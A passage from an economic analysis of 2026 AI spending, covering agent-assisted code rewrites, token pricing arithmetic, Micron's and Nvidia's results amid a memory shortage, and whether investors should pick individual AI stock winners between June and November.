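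Rewriting is also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's developers moved about 535,000 lines of the tool, which runs JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. Willison (2026) considers Bun's existing tests crucial to the rewrite, because they could check the new version automatically. Agents have no old program to guide them when they design a new product, and even in a rewrite they can miss behavior that the old code never made explicit. No person read all of GitHub's new code, so GitHub may have to spend more later to fix bugs.

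GitHub's project also shows how a survey of savings can miss a real gain. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents, so the project probably didn't save GitHub $1.5 million that it would otherwise have spent. GitHub's costs rose by at least $137,000, but it got software that ran three to six times faster in its own tests, or more in an optional setup. An executive reporting only cost reductions would leave this project out, even though the AI supplier would have made a new sale.

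AI can also replace purchases from software companies. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build one with AI coding tools. The buyer saves the license fee, minus what it spends on tokens, staff and later maintenance. Part of the AI industry's revenue is therefore money that companies used to spend on other software, which is a risk for a company like Microsoft that sells both.

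### Falling prices and rising bills

A company's AI bill can rise even as each token gets cheaper. A chatbot answers a question once, but an agent may read files, write code, run tests and try again, using tokens at every step. Chui wrote that the number of tokens companies use has grown faster than the cost of each one has fallen. He based this on what finance chiefs and AI managers are discussing rather than on a series of measured prices, but his claim fits Uber's experience.

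Suppose a customer uses 10 billion tokens a month at $5 per million, and the price then falls by 60%.

| Tokens per month | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $5 | $50,000 |
| 20 billion | $2 | $40,000 |
| 25 billion | $2 | $50,000 |
| 40 billion | $2 | $80,000 |

If a provider cuts its price by 60%, a customer's use has to grow to two and a half times its earlier level to keep the provider's revenue the same. If use only doubles, revenue falls by 20%, and if it quadruples, revenue rises by 60%. Anthropic's third quarter resembled the case in which revenue rises, since its revenue grew 47% even though lower prices and discounts held it back.

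Higher revenue doesn't guarantee a better return on data centers. Suppose use quadruples and revenue rises by 60%, but better chips and software let each server process only twice as many tokens. The provider then needs twice as many servers, so revenue per server falls by 20%. If each server could process four times as many tokens, the provider could earn the extra revenue with the same number of servers. Falling prices are therefore much less dangerous when they come from more efficient computing than when providers cut them to fill idle servers.

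Customers can also cut their bills by choosing cheaper models. In June, the price of renting computing power was falling, but the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still far more expensive than others. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that some companies only "need a reliable workhorse — not a supercar". A company that moved half its work to a model costing a tenth as much would cut its bill by 45%. The lab behind the more expensive model would lose that revenue, but a cloud company could still earn money from running the cheaper one.

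Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that cheaper computing would help hyperscalers because they spend so much on it. That is true of capacity they rent from others or use for their own products. But a lower price reduces their revenue from capacity they sell, unless customers use enough extra to make up for it.

About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organization had limited its use of AI because of operating costs. The 6% whose organizations gained the most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had restricted their use of coding agents. That group had only 92 respondents, so the ratio is uncertain, but it suggests that some of the organizations that benefit most from AI would use more of it if it were cheaper.

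## Chipmakers: the suppliers paid by this spending

Companies that sell equipment to data centers are paid long before anyone knows whether AI is worth its price to the businesses that use it. When a hyperscaler buys $1 billion of accelerators, the chipmaker reports $1 billion in revenue on delivery and keeps the money even if the data center later stands half empty. The buyer spreads the cost over several years while it waits for customers.

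### Micron's results as a test of demand

Micron's shares closed 13.2% lower on June 23, after rising nearly 800% in a year. Investors regarded its results, due the next day, as a test of demand for AI.

Micron published its quarterly results after the market closed on June 24 (Micron, 2026). Revenue for the quarter that ended in May was $41.5 billion, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. Analysts had expected $36.7 billion, according to AP's *Micron* (2026). The two divisions that sell to data centers brought in 61% of the total. Micron forecast revenue of about $50 billion for the next quarter.

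Actual revenue in that quarter was even higher, at $54.2 billion. Micron then forecast revenue of $60 billion to $63 billion for the quarter ending in November, above the $57 billion analysts had expected (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*).

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Adjusted gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $23.9 billion | 75% | 74.9% |
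| May 2026 | $41.5 billion | 74% | 84.9% |
| August 2026 | $54.2 billion | 31% | 87.0% |
| November 2026 (forecast) | $60–63 billion | about 13% | about 86% |

Micron's June results were strong, but they reassured investors only briefly. On the afternoon of Friday, June 26, shares of the data-storage companies Western Digital and Sandisk were down 12% and 7%. Gavin and Nguyen, in *AI's most explosive hardware trades are hitting a wall*, attributed part of that day's selling to a report that OpenAI might delay its IPO until 2027. Micron's results could do little to ease that worry because they covered only sales through May and a forecast through August, while investors wondered whether AI companies would earn enough to keep buying for years.

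### Why memory became scarce

An accelerator sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. AI systems therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the accelerator. Memory makers produce HBM from the same kind of silicon wafers as the ordinary DRAM in laptops, but each gigabyte of HBM takes up more factory capacity. As orders for HBM grow, less capacity remains for other memory.

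AI data centers also need large amounts of ordinary memory, and new factories take years to build. Micron expected DRAM shipments, measured by data capacity, to grow only about 20% to 25% in 2026, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, while Amazon's capex budget for the year was up more than 70% and Alphabet's had more than doubled. Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2027.

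When memory is scarce, buyers bid against one another until some drop out. A company with a nearly finished data center will pay far more for the memory it still needs than a laptop maker will, because an idle site costs so much. The extra money is almost all profit for the memory maker, since a higher price doesn't make a chip more expensive to produce. Micron's production costs rose only 10% in the year to May, while its revenue more than quadrupled.

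If Micron sold 22% more memory than a year earlier, in line with expected growth in DRAM shipments, then memory that sold for $100 in spring 2025 sold for about $365 a year later, while the cost of making it fell from $62 to $56. Micron's gross margin rose from 38% to 85%. In *Micron postQ*, Ansari and Garg (2026) also attribute much of the record quarter to higher prices.

People buying phones and laptops paid these prices too. The gross margin of Micron's division for mobile devices and PCs rose from 24% to 87%, above the 83% of the division that sells memory to large cloud companies. Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices on June 25, and Microsoft said the same day that it would raise Xbox console prices. Microsoft expected storage and memory prices to double by the fall of 2027.

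For hyperscalers, expensive memory lowers the return on a data center. Suppose memory accounts for $0.6 billion of the equipment in the hypothetical $10 billion site, and its price triples. The site now costs $11.2 billion, and depreciation rises by $0.2 billion a year. If revenue stays the same, yearly profit drops from about $1 billion to less than $0.8 billion, and the return falls from about 10% to 7%. The owner would have to charge customers about 16% more to restore the 10% return. Microsoft faces the same problem on a larger scale, with $25 billion of extra component costs.

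### What Nvidia's sales prove

Nvidia reported on November 17 that its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, up 103% from a year earlier. Data center sales made up about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $207 billion on capex in the September quarter, so nearly 30% of that may have gone to Nvidia. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's quarter ended almost a month later and its hyperscale category may include other companies.

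These sales are strong evidence that orders continued. Some investors had feared in June that hyperscalers would soon cut back, but the hyperscalers had not done so by late October. The sales don't show whether the buyers are building too many data centers, because companies buy accelerators for data centers they don't need too. In August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI's tokens were "productive and profitable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia's revenue isn't evidence of that, because Nvidia records the sale before the buyer has used the chips to produce any tokens.

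Part of Nvidia's growth came from customers with less money than the hyperscalers. Sales to a group that includes smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, while sales to hyperscalers grew about 70%, judging from the figures. AI clouds such as CoreWeave don't have profits from search or online shopping to draw on, so their orders depend more on lenders and on a few large customers of their own.

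Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter was weaker than it looked. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion, 12% more than in the quarter it had just reported, but the new quarter has an extra week (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026). Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, so gross profit per week would stay roughly flat. The slowdown could turn out to be smaller, because companies often forecast cautiously and the extra week may not add a full week of deliveries.

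The lower margin is probably partly due to the cost of the memory Nvidia buys for its own systems. By August, Nvidia had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year. If Nvidia passes those costs on, hyperscalers will pay for expensive memory a second time, through the price of accelerators.

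### Why suppliers need spending to keep growing

A chipmaker's sales depend on how much its customers spend each year. If they spend the same amount two years in a row, the chipmaker's sales stop growing, even though its customers are still adding data centers.

Chipmakers' sales can fall even while demand for AI rises. Suppose a cloud company owns 1.0 million accelerators and needs 1.5 million next year and 1.8 million the year after. It buys 500,000 in the first year and 300,000 in the second. Its computing capacity grows 20% in the second year, but its orders drop 40%. Replacing old chips would make the drop smaller, by an amount that depends on how long accelerators last.

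The effect on share prices can be much larger, because investors pay more for each dollar of profit when they expect profits to grow. The table shows a hypothetical chipmaker whose sales have just doubled to $100 billion and whose profit is half of its sales.

| Customers' spending next year | Rises 50% | Stays flat | Falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's sales | $150 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion |
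| Profit | $75 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| What investors pay per dollar of profit | $20 | $12 | $10 |
| Value of the company | $1,500 billion | $600 billion | $400 billion |

If investors expected spending to rise 50% and it stays flat, the company loses 60% of its value even though its sales match their record. Profit below expectations would alone cut the value by a third. The rest of the loss comes from investors paying less for each dollar of profit.

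Memory makers also risk their prices falling as quickly as they rose. If Micron had sold the same amount of memory in the May quarter at half the price, its operating profit would have dropped 62%, from $33.3 billion to $12.6 billion. Constellation Research's *Micron's Q3 surges, outlook raised for Q4* (2026) calls the memory market historically "boom or bust". High prices encourage every maker to build factories, and the new supply can arrive after demand has slowed. Micron planned capital spending of about $27 billion for its 2026 fiscal year. It has tried to protect itself with multi-year customer agreements, and by the end of September it had signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply.

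Nvidia has also taken on more risk. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Its forecast implies that a quarter with $130 billion of sales would have production costs of about $37 billion, so the commitments equal more than ten quarters of production costs at that rate. Nvidia needs the commitments to secure scarce parts, but if orders weakened, it could have to pay for parts it couldn't use. Shilov puts its total commitments, including those to customers, at $540 billion. The money promised to customers would also be at risk if they got into financial trouble.

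Nvidia's stock closed on October 30 about 12% below its peak, mostly because investors already feared that its biggest customers would have to scale back spending in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). But Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had all just told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

Nvidia's shares then fell much further, partly for a reason specific to the company. They closed 14% lower at $125.53 on November 20, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was examining potential accounting issues at Nvidia. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, reports that the company had lost nearly half its market value, about $2.7 trillion, since October. Reuters could not establish which accounting issues the regulator was examining, and many such investigations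 end without action.

At that price, Nvidia's shares cost less than 12 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. Investors evidently doubted that the profit would last or that its accounts were accurate.

### Intel's fall in October

Intel's shares closed almost 29% lower at $65.76 on Friday, October 30, their worst day since 1974. Investors were reacting to Intel's fourth-quarter revenue forecast of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the roughly $17 billion analysts had expected. The fall came one day after Alphabet's record drop, but a decline in AI spending did not cause it. Intel's data-center revenue had risen nearly 80% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, and its quarterly profit had beaten forecasts.

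The weakness was in PCs, for which Intel makes processors. AI data centers were buying so much memory that PCs had become more expensive and fewer people were buying them. Research firms estimated that global PC shipments had fallen by between 21% and 22.4%, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). Intel's finance chief expected the slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027. Intel had also shut down a factory in Israel after an explosion killed two workers.

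Intel is still a useful example of how sharply shares can fall when their price depends on growth. Intel's shares had nearly quadrupled between January and late June because investors expected AI agents to need more of its processors. The middle of its forecast range was about 9% below what analysts expected, but the shares fell by more than three times that percentage in a day. Broadcom's shares had reacted similarly to its forecast in June.

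The PC slump could eventually hurt memory makers too. Micron's division for mobile devices and PCs still provided about a quarter of its revenue in the August quarter. While memory is scarce, data centers can buy what PC makers no longer do. If AI orders slowed during a PC slump, Micron would have too few buyers in both markets. In Seoul, SK Hynix closed down 7% and Samsung 3% on October 30.

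## The view that investors must now pick winners

Chipmakers' shares roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while shares in the companies buying the chips mostly stagnated or fell. Several fund managers and analysts concluded that investors could no longer buy AI shares as a group and had to pick winners. AI shares did move in different directions over the following months, but some of the choices that looked safest in June lost money.

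The clearest statements in June that investors must now pick winners came from sources other than Bloomberg, which some people credit with the idea. Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advice company deVere Group, said the Magnificent Seven's time as a single trade was ending, according to Financial Nigeria's *$2.3 trillion wiped off Magnificent Seven as ‘great AI reckoning’ begins* (2026). In *AI moves into the real economy*, Adams (2026) of the fund manager T. Rowe Price wrote that AI investing was becoming broader and more industrial, which favored "a selective investment approach". Seema Shah of Principal Asset Management had given similar advice in spring, calling careful selection in technology "critical", ABC 17 News reported.

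Bloomberg sources offered other views. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence saw little change in the outlook for AI, Axios reported in June. *Hedge Funds Are Split Over How to Trade This AI-Fueled Market* (Parmar, 2026), a Bloomberg story, described professional investors who disagreed about whether to own AI shares at all.

### From different companies to different prices

AI shares used to rise together. Hargreaves Lansdown's *The one question that will shape the AI trade* (2026) describes how the Magnificent Seven surged together on AI hype in recent years. That pattern had ended before June. According to Morningstar's *After the Latest AI Stock Rally, Investors Face a Reality Check* (2026), investors spent the first quarter worrying about what AI would do to software companies. In the second quarter they turned to companies building AI infrastructure and lost interest in the Magnificent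 Seven.

Supporters of picking winners point out that the companies differ in cash flow and in how much AI revenue they can show. These differences existed in June but grew later. Results available that month showed that all four hyperscalers still had positive free cash flow, although Amazon's was close to zero. Differences in revenue were easier to see, because Microsoft and Amazon published figures for AI sales and Meta had no comparable figure.

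The argument also assumes that these companies cannot all earn a good return. Nobody could test that in June, because while demand for computing far exceeds supply, even a badly run data center can find customers, and all four companies might do well. The assumption becomes much more plausible once supply catches up and they have to compete on price.

Even if all of this is right, investors should not necessarily try to pick winners. Suppose five AI shares cost $100 each, and in five years one is worth $300 and the others are worth $60 each. An investor who buys all five gains 8%. An investor who picks one at random has an 80% chance of losing 40% of her money. Picking one share does better than buying all five, on average, only if the investor's chance of finding the winner is more than one in five. Large differences between companies increase both the gains from good judgment and the losses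 from poor judgment.

The Swiss bank UBS instead advised investors to spread their money within AI and across other industries, although it expected AI to remain decisive for their returns, according to 金融界.

### The split between chipmakers and hyperscalers

In June, picking winners usually meant choosing companies that sell AI equipment over those that buy it. Axios described investors moving from companies spending on AI to suppliers such as Micron and Intel. The gap between the two groups was enormous by the end of the month, but gaps among the chipmakers were also large, as figures in Cooper (2026, *Melius Research*) show.

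| Shares | Change since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Micron | +325% |
| Fund of memory-chip companies | +166% |
| AMD | +158% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | more than +90% |
| Broadcom | +14% |
| Nvidia | +12% |
| Magnificent Seven index | −3.4% |
| Microsoft | −24% |

The company figures come from Cooper's article, published just after the market closed on June 25. The figures for the fund and the two indexes come from 金融界, which published them before American markets opened on June 30.

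JPMorgan attributed the split largely to "the spectacular revision in the 2026 plans by hyperscalers", Hargreaves Lansdown reports. A bigger budget lowers a hyperscaler's free cash flow and raises chipmakers' revenue, which hurts hyperscalers' shares and helps chipmakers', even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

JPMorgan expected AI capital spending by the largest companies to rise 100% in 2026. The June guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta implied that their total capital spending would rise about 80%, from roughly $290 billion to $520 billion. JPMorgan's figure may be higher because it covers AI alone. Either increase was big enough to move both groups of shares.

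But the explanation does not fit Nvidia well, because its shares had risen only 12% even though it received more of the hyperscalers' money than any other chipmaker. Investors had expected Nvidia to earn a great deal, so its share price already reflected much of its success. The jump in memory prices surprised them more, and Micron's profit forecasts rose with it. Even after Micron's shares had more than quadrupled, they cost only 11 times expected profit, compared with 24 times for Nvidia.

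Profit growth explained much less of the rise in other chip shares. Marvell's share price had more than tripled in 2026, and its ratio of price to past profit had gone from about 30 to nearly 100, according to Audacy (2026). The price and the ratio grew by roughly the same factor, so almost all of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. Micron's profit was already growing, whereas investors in Marvell were betting on later growth.

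### What analysts recommended

On June 23, Ben Reitzes, head of technology research at Melius Research, told CNBC viewers to buy the falling shares of Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and Dell, and to hold off on Microsoft, Oracle and Google. "Why bother owning hyperscalers?" he asked, since they were handing their money to the companies he preferred. He compared computing power to oil and thought the industry was three years into a 20-year trend.

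Reitzes wanted to see how hyperscalers would charge for AI before he bought their shares. They were still choosing between monthly subscriptions and charging by use, and Stocktwits reports that he called Microsoft's strategy a mess. The complaint was reasonable for Copilot but less so for Azure, which already charged by use and was growing 40% a year.

His own list shows that suppliers can have problems with pricing too. Dell's revenue from AI servers had risen more than eightfold in a year, but its gross margin had dropped from 21.1% to 17.8%. Dell assembles servers from other companies' expensive chips, so much of what hyperscalers and AI clouds pay it goes to chipmakers.

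Steve Eisman, an investor known from the book and film *The Big Short*, was also bearish on hyperscalers but not on Nvidia. He compared the cloud companies to airlines, which need a lot of capital and have little control over prices, according to Benzinga's *'Big Short' Star Steve Eisman Turns Bearish On Hyperscalers (But Not Nvidia)* (2026). He also expected Meta and Microsoft to sell new shares, as Alphabet had.

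Tom Lee, head of research at Fundstrat, thought hyperscalers would eventually gain a lasting advantage over rivals from their heavy spending on machines to do work that people now do. He said investors were struggling with the companies' change from businesses that needed few assets and produced plenty of cash to ones that need many assets.

Lee and Eisman disagreed about whether expensive assets such as data centers keep competitors out, as Lee believes, or force every competitor to keep spending, as happens with airlines. Rising profit margins at AWS and Google Cloud support Lee's view so far, but both were selling during a shortage. His point about replacing labor has less support, since few respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had shrunk their organization's workforce.

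Dan Ives of Wedbush still backed the big technology companies spending on AI. At the end of June he wrote that technology shares faced another "gut check" over the next few weeks, and he expected July's results to "further validate the AI Revolution buildout", Quartz (2026) reported. He expected worries about the cost to continue until then.

### What hedge funds did

Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy clients and can bet on prices falling, had invested based on opposite opinions. Parmar gives their returns for the first five months of 2026, before most of June's losses.

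| Fund manager | Position | Return, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whale Rock | large technology bets | 58% |
| Avala Global | large technology bets | 41% |
| Coatue | betting on a long AI boom | 19% |
| Viking Global | less exposed to shares than usual | 0.8% |
| Renaissance Technologies | computer models betting on a fall | −11% |

Andreas Halvorsen, who runs Viking, was worried about high share prices, the cost of AI, inflation and weak economic growth. His caution had been expensive, since the Nasdaq 100 gained 20% over the same period. But that gain also makes the bulls' returns less impressive. Coatue, which manages $70 billion and had bet heavily on AI, did slightly worse than the index, which anyone can buy through a cheap fund.

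Avala did far better, but it made 31% in May alone, which implies a gain of only about 8% over the previous four months. A single exceptional month is weak evidence of skill. Avala also hadn't chosen between suppliers and spenders, since its five largest shareholdings included Amazon and Microsoft as well as Nvidia.

Most technology funds were still betting on the whole sector. The research firm PivotalPath found that their exposure to the Nasdaq Composite over the previous year was the highest since 1998 and twice the historical average. For each 1% the index moved, the funds tended to move about 0.8% in the same direction. Their managers picked individual companies, but their clients would still lose money in a broad fall.

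### Why picking was harder than it looked

Reitzes complained that hyperscalers "don't generate cash", but the worse that problem became, the sooner they would have to cut their orders from Nvidia and Micron. By July 17 some investors were preparing for slower growth in hyperscaler spending (Masoni, 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Later that month, Fortune published analysts' average forecast that the four companies would spend $724 billion in 2026 and nearly $950 billion in 2027, an increase of about 31%. That would still be very fast growth, but much slower than in 2026. If investors had priced a chipmaker's shares for another year of 80% growth, it could disappoint them even if every hyperscaler spent as much as it had promised.

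Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, doubted that buyers of AI shares understood what they owned. He placed investments on a range from analysis of ordinary, understandable companies to speculation, and put AI shares closer to speculation, according to *Howard Marks* (Phillips, 2026). If he is right, choosing one AI company over another takes knowledge that investors don't yet have. Investors could see from Micron's accounts that memory was scarce, but the value of its shares depended on how long the shortage would last, which the accounts didn't show.

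A broad fall also hurts investors who pick individual stocks. In the last full week of June, investors sold both memory makers and the Magnificent Seven, and the S&P 500 closed the week 2% lower, according to Dow Jones' *Tech Stocks Just Had One of Their Worst Weeks in a Year* (2026). In the dot-com crash, the most extreme precedent, the Nasdaq 100 lost 83% over about two and a half years. An investor who correctly picked the best internet company in 2000 could still have lost most of her money and waited years to recover it.

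Many people own AI shares without choosing them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make up more than a fifth of the S&P 500's value, so someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index has more than $2,000 in those four companies. *We're All AI Investors Now, and That's Risky* (2026), a Bloomberg column published in September, argued that Americans were betting on AI whether they liked it or not. These savers held AI shares as a group and could have avoided the losers only by leaving the index fund.

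### July to September: the leaders change

The chip rally ended at the start of July, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 12% in two sessions while the Dow reached a record, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*. Investors were moving money from chips into software, an industry they had feared a few months earlier that AI would damage. In Schwab Network's *Why the Market is Separating AI Winners from Losers* (July 7, 2026), the investor Shay Boloor said that the argument over AI spending now differed from company to company.

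By the close on July 17, a large fund of chip shares was 20% below its June 22 record. Over the same period, Intel had fallen about 33% and Micron nearly 30%, but Nvidia only about 3%, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026). The shares that had risen most in the first half of the year fell furthest. John Roque of 22V Research called the decline "as rash now on the downside as it was rash on the upside".

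A week later the chip index was down 17% for July and heading for its worst month since June 2022, Fortune reported. It had gained 101% in the first half, so it was still up about 67% for the year. Investors who had owned chip shares since January were therefore far ahead of those who had owned Microsoft, but anyone who had switched from Microsoft to chips at the end of June had a large loss.

The hyperscalers' share prices then diverged during results season. Alphabet's shares plunged on July 23, and Microsoft's soared on July 30. Technology shares overall had fallen for several days that week before rising on July 30, according to *Wall Street is growing increasingly uneasy at the AI investment bubble* (Ruwitch, 2026).

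The mood improved in August, when ChinaTechNews described anxiety about capital spending as fading. Bloomberg's column of September 21 described the stock market as soaring on hopes for AI.

Investors did not return to their June preferences after the recovery. On September 14, Nvidia's shares fell while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, wrote that investors were beginning to separate companies that needed endless capital spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Investors had punished hyperscalers in June for spending and rewarded chipmakers for receiving the money, so it was consistent for the prospect of less spending in September to lift hyperscalers' shares and lower chipmakers'. Together, the two reactions show that investors who favored suppliers over hyperscalers were mostly betting that budgets would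 keep rising faster than expected.

### October and November: two kinds of fall

Two consecutive days in October make it hard to say whether AI shares still moved as a group. On October 29, Alphabet had its record fall while most other shares rose. On October 30, the S&P 500 had its worst day since June, according to Fortune's *tech stocks* page, which blamed an AI sell-off. Intel fell furthest, because of weak PC sales, but the losses extended well beyond companies that had reported bad news.

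On November 2, Fortune described the supply of capital as the next shortage facing the AI boom. Here & Now's *What’s behind turbulent week on Wall Street* (2026) reported that shares rallied after the November 3 congressional elections, then fell again on November 5 as investors weighed uncertainty about AI. CBS News' *Stocks plunge as investors take cover amid growing uncertainty* (2026) also reported that other stock markets fell and that AI was only one of several risks concerning investors.

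The research firm Citrini declared the end of the AI trade as investors had known it and recommended neglected companies in the ordinary economy that could do well with persistent inflation and high interest rates, according to MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026). Choosing winners had come to include leaving AI altogether. Others thought the boom was only delayed and saw a chance to buy at a discount, while pessimists warned that AI spending could stop suddenly, according to Thoelcke's *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (2026).

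Nvidia then had troubles that no forecast of AI demand would have predicted. Jensen Huang left the company in early November, and Fortune calculated that his departure had cut the price investors paid per dollar of Nvidia's profit by a third. News of a regulator's inquiry followed on November 20. According to *The AI boom had a really bad week* (Nam, 2026), AI shares and the wider market both fell hard that week, raising concern about the financial system and the economy. Anthropic's shares still ended the week above the price of its recent initial public offering.

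The selling did not last. On November 29, Fortune wrote that technology shares had had "a big rebound" and were facing "another moment of truth". So investors began December less afraid than they had been at the worst of November, but they had not settled the question that caused their fear.

### How June's choices turned out

The following figures test some of June's choices. They cover different periods, so they can't rank the shares against one another.

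| Shares | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fund of chip shares | June 23 close to July 17 close | about −13% |
| Micron | June 23 close to July 17 close | about −19% |
| Microsoft | June 30 close to October 13 | about +44% |
| Alphabet | June offering price to after-hours trading on October 28 | about −18% |
| Nvidia | June 25 to November 20 close | about −40% |

Buying chip shares during the June 23 fall went badly at first. The chip fund closed 7.9% lower that day, after its record on June 22, and was 20% below the record at the July 17 close. Someone who bought at the June 23 close had lost about 13% by then. Lee had recommended buying too. He found 17 earlier days since 2011 on which chip shares fell at least 6%, and argued that such falls were usually buying opportunities, according to Goldstein in *Here's what happened after 17 other one-day plunges in semiconductor stocks*. His sample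 is small, and it leaves out the dot-com crash, the period that most worried the people selling in June. Lee's belief that data centers will give hyperscalers a lasting advantage will take years to test, so one bad month doesn't refute it.

The fall in Nvidia's shares counts more against Reitzes and Eisman's choice of the company than against their reasoning about demand. Hyperscalers kept buying, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year. Much of the fall came from Huang's departure and the regulator's inquiry, which are the kind of risk an investor takes by owning one company instead of the whole group. The fall is also measured to the end of a very bad week, and the shares may have recovered part of it in the rebound that followed.

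Investors who avoided hyperscalers were right about Alphabet but wrong about Microsoft. Eisman expected both Meta and Microsoft to sell shares, which hadn't happened by the end of October, although Meta was preparing a new class of stock that would make a sale easier. Ives was right that July's results would confirm demand for cloud computing, since growth sped up at Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Alphabet's shares fell anyway, so confirmed demand wasn't enough to lift every spender's shares.

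Those who expected hyperscalers' shares to diverge were right, but the divergence favored Microsoft, which had been the weakest of the four in June and was on Reitzes's list of shares to avoid until the payoff was clear. Azure's results on July 29 made the payoff somewhat clearer, and Microsoft's shares had risen 15% by the next day's close.
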